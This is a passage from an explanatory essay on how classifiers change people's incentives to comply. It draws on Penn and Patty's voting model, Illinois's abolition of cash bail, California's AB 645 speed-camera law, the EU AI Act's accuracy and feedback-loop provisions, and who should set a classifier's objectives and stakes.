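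The same process can disable a useful rule. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 16% of people comply without an incentive, and a majority of voters wants 82% to comply. The designer mostly wants accurate labels, but values a correct refusal only 0.9 times as much as a correct reward. At 82% compliance, too many people still fail to comply for the designer to label everyone well, so it does better by refusing everybody. The voters then have no reason to set any stakes, and compliance stays at 16%.

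If someone outside the vote fixed the stakes at 5, the designer would use the signal and 86% would comply. The designer, the middle voter and the community as a whole would be better off. Penn and Patty conclude that in such cases it may be better not to let the public set the stakes. The example depends on a small difference in the designer's payoff, though, which is 0.760 with the useful rule and 0.757 with the useless one.

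### What the voting result assumes

The result depends on several assumptions that often fail:

- *The money stays in the community.* Without a balanced budget, Penn and Patty note, everyone would vote for larger rewards. If the fines go to a contractor or another level of government, voters lose the payments that made high stakes attractive.
- *Voters know the rule.* Suppose they set stakes of 4.4 for a cutoff of 0.5, and the designer quietly raises it to 2. If drivers notice but voters don't, compliance falls from 82% to 44%, and the designer has regained control.
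- *Everyone values other people's compliance equally.* If pedestrians care more about speeding than drivers do, there are more than two ideal levels of k. The voter with the middle cost may no longer decide, and there may be no level that beats every other in a vote.
- *The people the rule classifies are the people who vote.* In Massachusetts, many of the extra speeding tickets seem to have gone to drivers from out of state, who had no say in the town's finances.

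### The end of cash bail in Illinois

Penn and Patty cite the abolition of cash bail as a real reform of this kind, because it makes a high pretrial risk score matter less. In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail, under the Pretrial Fairness Act. Previously, defendants who couldn't pay stayed in jail. The MacArthur Foundation's *Illinois bail reform makes justice system more equitable and fair* explains that courts now release people unless a prosecutor petitions for detention and a judge agrees after a hearing.

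The law lowered the stakes for only some defendants. Those whose charges don't allow detention have much less to lose from looking risky, but when a charge does allow it, a defendant whom the judge considers dangerous can no longer buy release.

Bail money also gave defendants a reason to come to court, since they could lose it by staying away. The incentive model therefore predicts more missed hearings without it. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago studied the first year, and two accounts of their findings differ, though neither reports an increase. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois experiment eliminating cash bail hasn't shown crime spike one year in* reports that missed hearings fell from 17% to 15%, while Hancock (2024), in *A year after end of cash bail*, reports no change.

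Prison Legal News' *Illinois pretrial incarceration becomes less random* breaks down the rate of warrants for missing court in 22 counties. The rate fell from 13.5% to 11.5% overall, but rose from 13.1% to 16.1% for the more serious of the charges that don't allow detention. The model predicts a rise there, because those defendants didn't risk losing money or facing a detention hearing if they missed court. But the law may also have raised the rate by freeing people whom courts would once have jailed, and who then couldn't have missed a hearing.

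An earlier reform in Cook County, which includes Chicago, is slightly better evidence because it did not greatly change how many people the courts released. The Circuit Court of Cook County reports that the share of released felony defendants who missed a hearing rose from 17% to 20%. The share accused of a new crime stayed at about 17%.

The effect on jails faded. Olson, Griffin and Stemen found in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* that the county's jail held 14% fewer people by January 2024, but that the drop didn't last. The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois ended cash bail* (2026) says the jail population has since risen above its level before the law. Pretrial jail numbers have also rebounded across the state, according to Loyola's Center for Criminal Justice. Prosecutors and judges may have offset part of the reform by detaining more people, but more arrests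 or slower trials would also raise jail numbers.

Practice also differs between counties under the same law. WGLT (2026) reports preliminary findings that McLean County detains defendants at a higher rate than most Illinois counties. Reported crime fell in the law's first year, but Olson said the researchers were not claiming that the law caused the drop, and they did not rule out that crime would have fallen further without it.

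### California's speed cameras

California has tried to change the objective. AB 645, which the California Legislature titled *Vehicles* (2023), lets six cities test speed cameras. As enacted, it limits what a city can gain from fines:

- Fines must first cover the programme's costs. The city has to spend anything left over on measures that slow traffic, such as speed humps, within three years, or the money goes to a state transport fund.
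- The city must keep up its previous spending on such measures, so it can't use fines to free its own money for something else.
- The city can't pay the camera supplier per ticket or give it a share of the revenue. It may pay a separate company for each ticket processed, but only after a city employee has issued the ticket.

The law also lets a city keep a camera beyond 18 months only if the camera passes one of three tests or the city adds physical measures to slow traffic. The tests are that the speed 85% of vehicles stay within has fallen, that the number of vehicles going at least 10 mph over the limit has fallen by 20%, or that the number of drivers with repeat violations there has fallen by 20%.

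These tests are lenient. The first sets no minimum drop in speed, so a tenth of a mile per hour would pass. A faulty camera could pass the third by missing repeat offenders. But all three reward slower driving, or at least fewer violations, and none rewards a city for issuing more tickets.

The stakes for drivers are also modest. Fines start at $50 for going 11 mph over the limit and reach $200 at 26 mph over, or $500 for driving at 100 mph or more, and camera tickets carry no licence points. In Queensland, larger fines alone had no detectable effect on reoffending, so one might have expected drivers to ignore fines this small.

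San Francisco switched on its first speed cameras in March 2025. The city's transport agency reports in *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (SFMTA, 2026) that the share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit at camera sites fell from 11% to 2%. *18 months in, San Francisco's speed camera pilot proves effective* (Lindsey, 2026) puts the fall at 72% after six months and 84% after eighteen. The most likely reason for the difference from Queensland is that Queensland changed the size of the fine, while San Francisco made speeding drivers far more likely to be fined.

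The agency based its one-year figure on rubber tubes laid across the road, so the result didn't depend on how many speeders the cameras caught. That matters because warnings and citations rose in early 2026, partly because the agency had improved the cameras, while speeding kept falling.

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, but a fall of 84% is too large to dismiss as chance or a general change in driving. *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that 63% of vehicle owners who got a notice didn't get a second. This is weaker evidence, because someone who rarely passes a camera probably wouldn't get another anyway. The average doesn't show that every camera worked, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Tube Data from California Automated Speed Enforcement Program Showed Decreases*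 (2026) reports that speeding fell at most locations.

The bigger gap is in the evidence on crashes, because these figures don't establish that San Francisco's cameras have improved safety. Houston's red-light cameras also changed how people drove, but they didn't measurably reduce accidents. San Francisco's cameras have a better chance of improving safety because slower driving makes a crash less deadly. The law requires cities to report on collisions by the fifth year.

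The law hasn't completely removed the revenue motive, because the programme still relies on fines to cover its costs. San Francisco expects those costs to reach $7.4 million over five years, but the cameras bring in less money as they get better at deterring speeding. SFMTA says in its 2026 slides, *Speed Safety Camera Program*, that it will seek policy changes to allow more cameras and improve the programme's long-term finances. If the state agrees, it could fund the cameras from general taxes, so that the city has no financial reason to want drivers to speed.

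### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act mainly regulates data and accuracy. Its high-risk category includes systems that score people for credit, screen job applicants or decide school admissions. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and requires providers to state their accuracy in the instructions. It sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't address the provider's objective.

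Article 15 also covers feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This fits the patrol software that sent police to districts and then learned from the crimes they found there. It could also cover a lending model that keeps learning from defaults caused by the interest rates it sets, if a regulator accepted that the outputs were biased. The duty does not apply to a model that stops learning at release, even if its rates push many borrowers into default.

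The duty therefore covers effects on data, but it covers effects on behaviour only when they feed back into the system as data. The Act separately requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include harm that a classifier causes by changing outcomes. But it doesn't specifically require them to consider how a rule changes people's reasons to comply.

Most providers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

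### How much of the rule to publish

AB 645 requires a "Photo Enforced" sign within 500 feet of each camera, a list of the streets on the city's website and 60 days of warnings before the first fines. This publicity lets drivers know they can avoid fines by slowing down, but it also lets them brake at the camera and speed up afterwards. Lindsey, who writes for a group that campaigned for the cameras, says researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that drivers also slow down beyond the camera sites.

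How much the designer should publish depends on how easy it is to cheat. In Penn and Patty's cheating example, compliance was 98% when people couldn't cheat, 65% when they could, and 50% when they had no incentive. If people could cheat only because the designer had published the details, publishing everything would still be better than publishing nothing, but worse than explaining only what counts.

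Voters and regulators don't need the same information as the people the rule classifies. In the voting model, the only thing they need to know about the rule to choose the stakes is its incentive gap. A tax agency could let them calculate the gap by publishing how often it audits honest and dishonest taxpayers, as estimated from random audits, without revealing what triggers an audit. An independent auditor could inspect the full rule in private.

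### Designers or the public?

The argument for leaving objectives to designers is strongest where people can go elsewhere. An insurer knows far more than a legislature about how drivers respond, and it will lose careful drivers to a competitor if it charges them too much. Competition also tends to limit a firm's performative power, so a poor objective does less damage. Public control has drawbacks too, since voters may choose too much compliance or too little, and can disable a rule that would have helped them.

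Nobody can switch to another tax agency, court or traffic authority, though. The harm from speeding or tax evasion also falls on people who never deal with the classifier, and a designer has no reason to count that harm unless required to. The public should therefore choose the objective for these systems. If the agency chooses, it will pick an objective that suits its budget or performance targets, as the IRS may have done when it concentrated on tax credit claims that were cheap to audit.

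The public can set the objective and the stakes without designing the classifier. California's AB 645 restricts how San Francisco can spend the money from speed camera fines and shuts down cameras that don't reduce speeding, but it doesn't tell the city how to detect a speeding car. A legislature could write similar terms for tax audits or benefit checks. It would need a stricter test than California's and a measure of success that the agency can't produce by itself, such as random audits or, for speeding, road tubes that record how fast cars are going.

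Stakes are harder to delegate safely, because a designer who controls both the rule and the stakes can induce almost any behaviour. A legislature should at least cap the stakes and review the cap whenever the designer changes the rule. Otherwise, a fine that was reasonable when the classifier seldom made mistakes could remain after a new version starts fining careful drivers.
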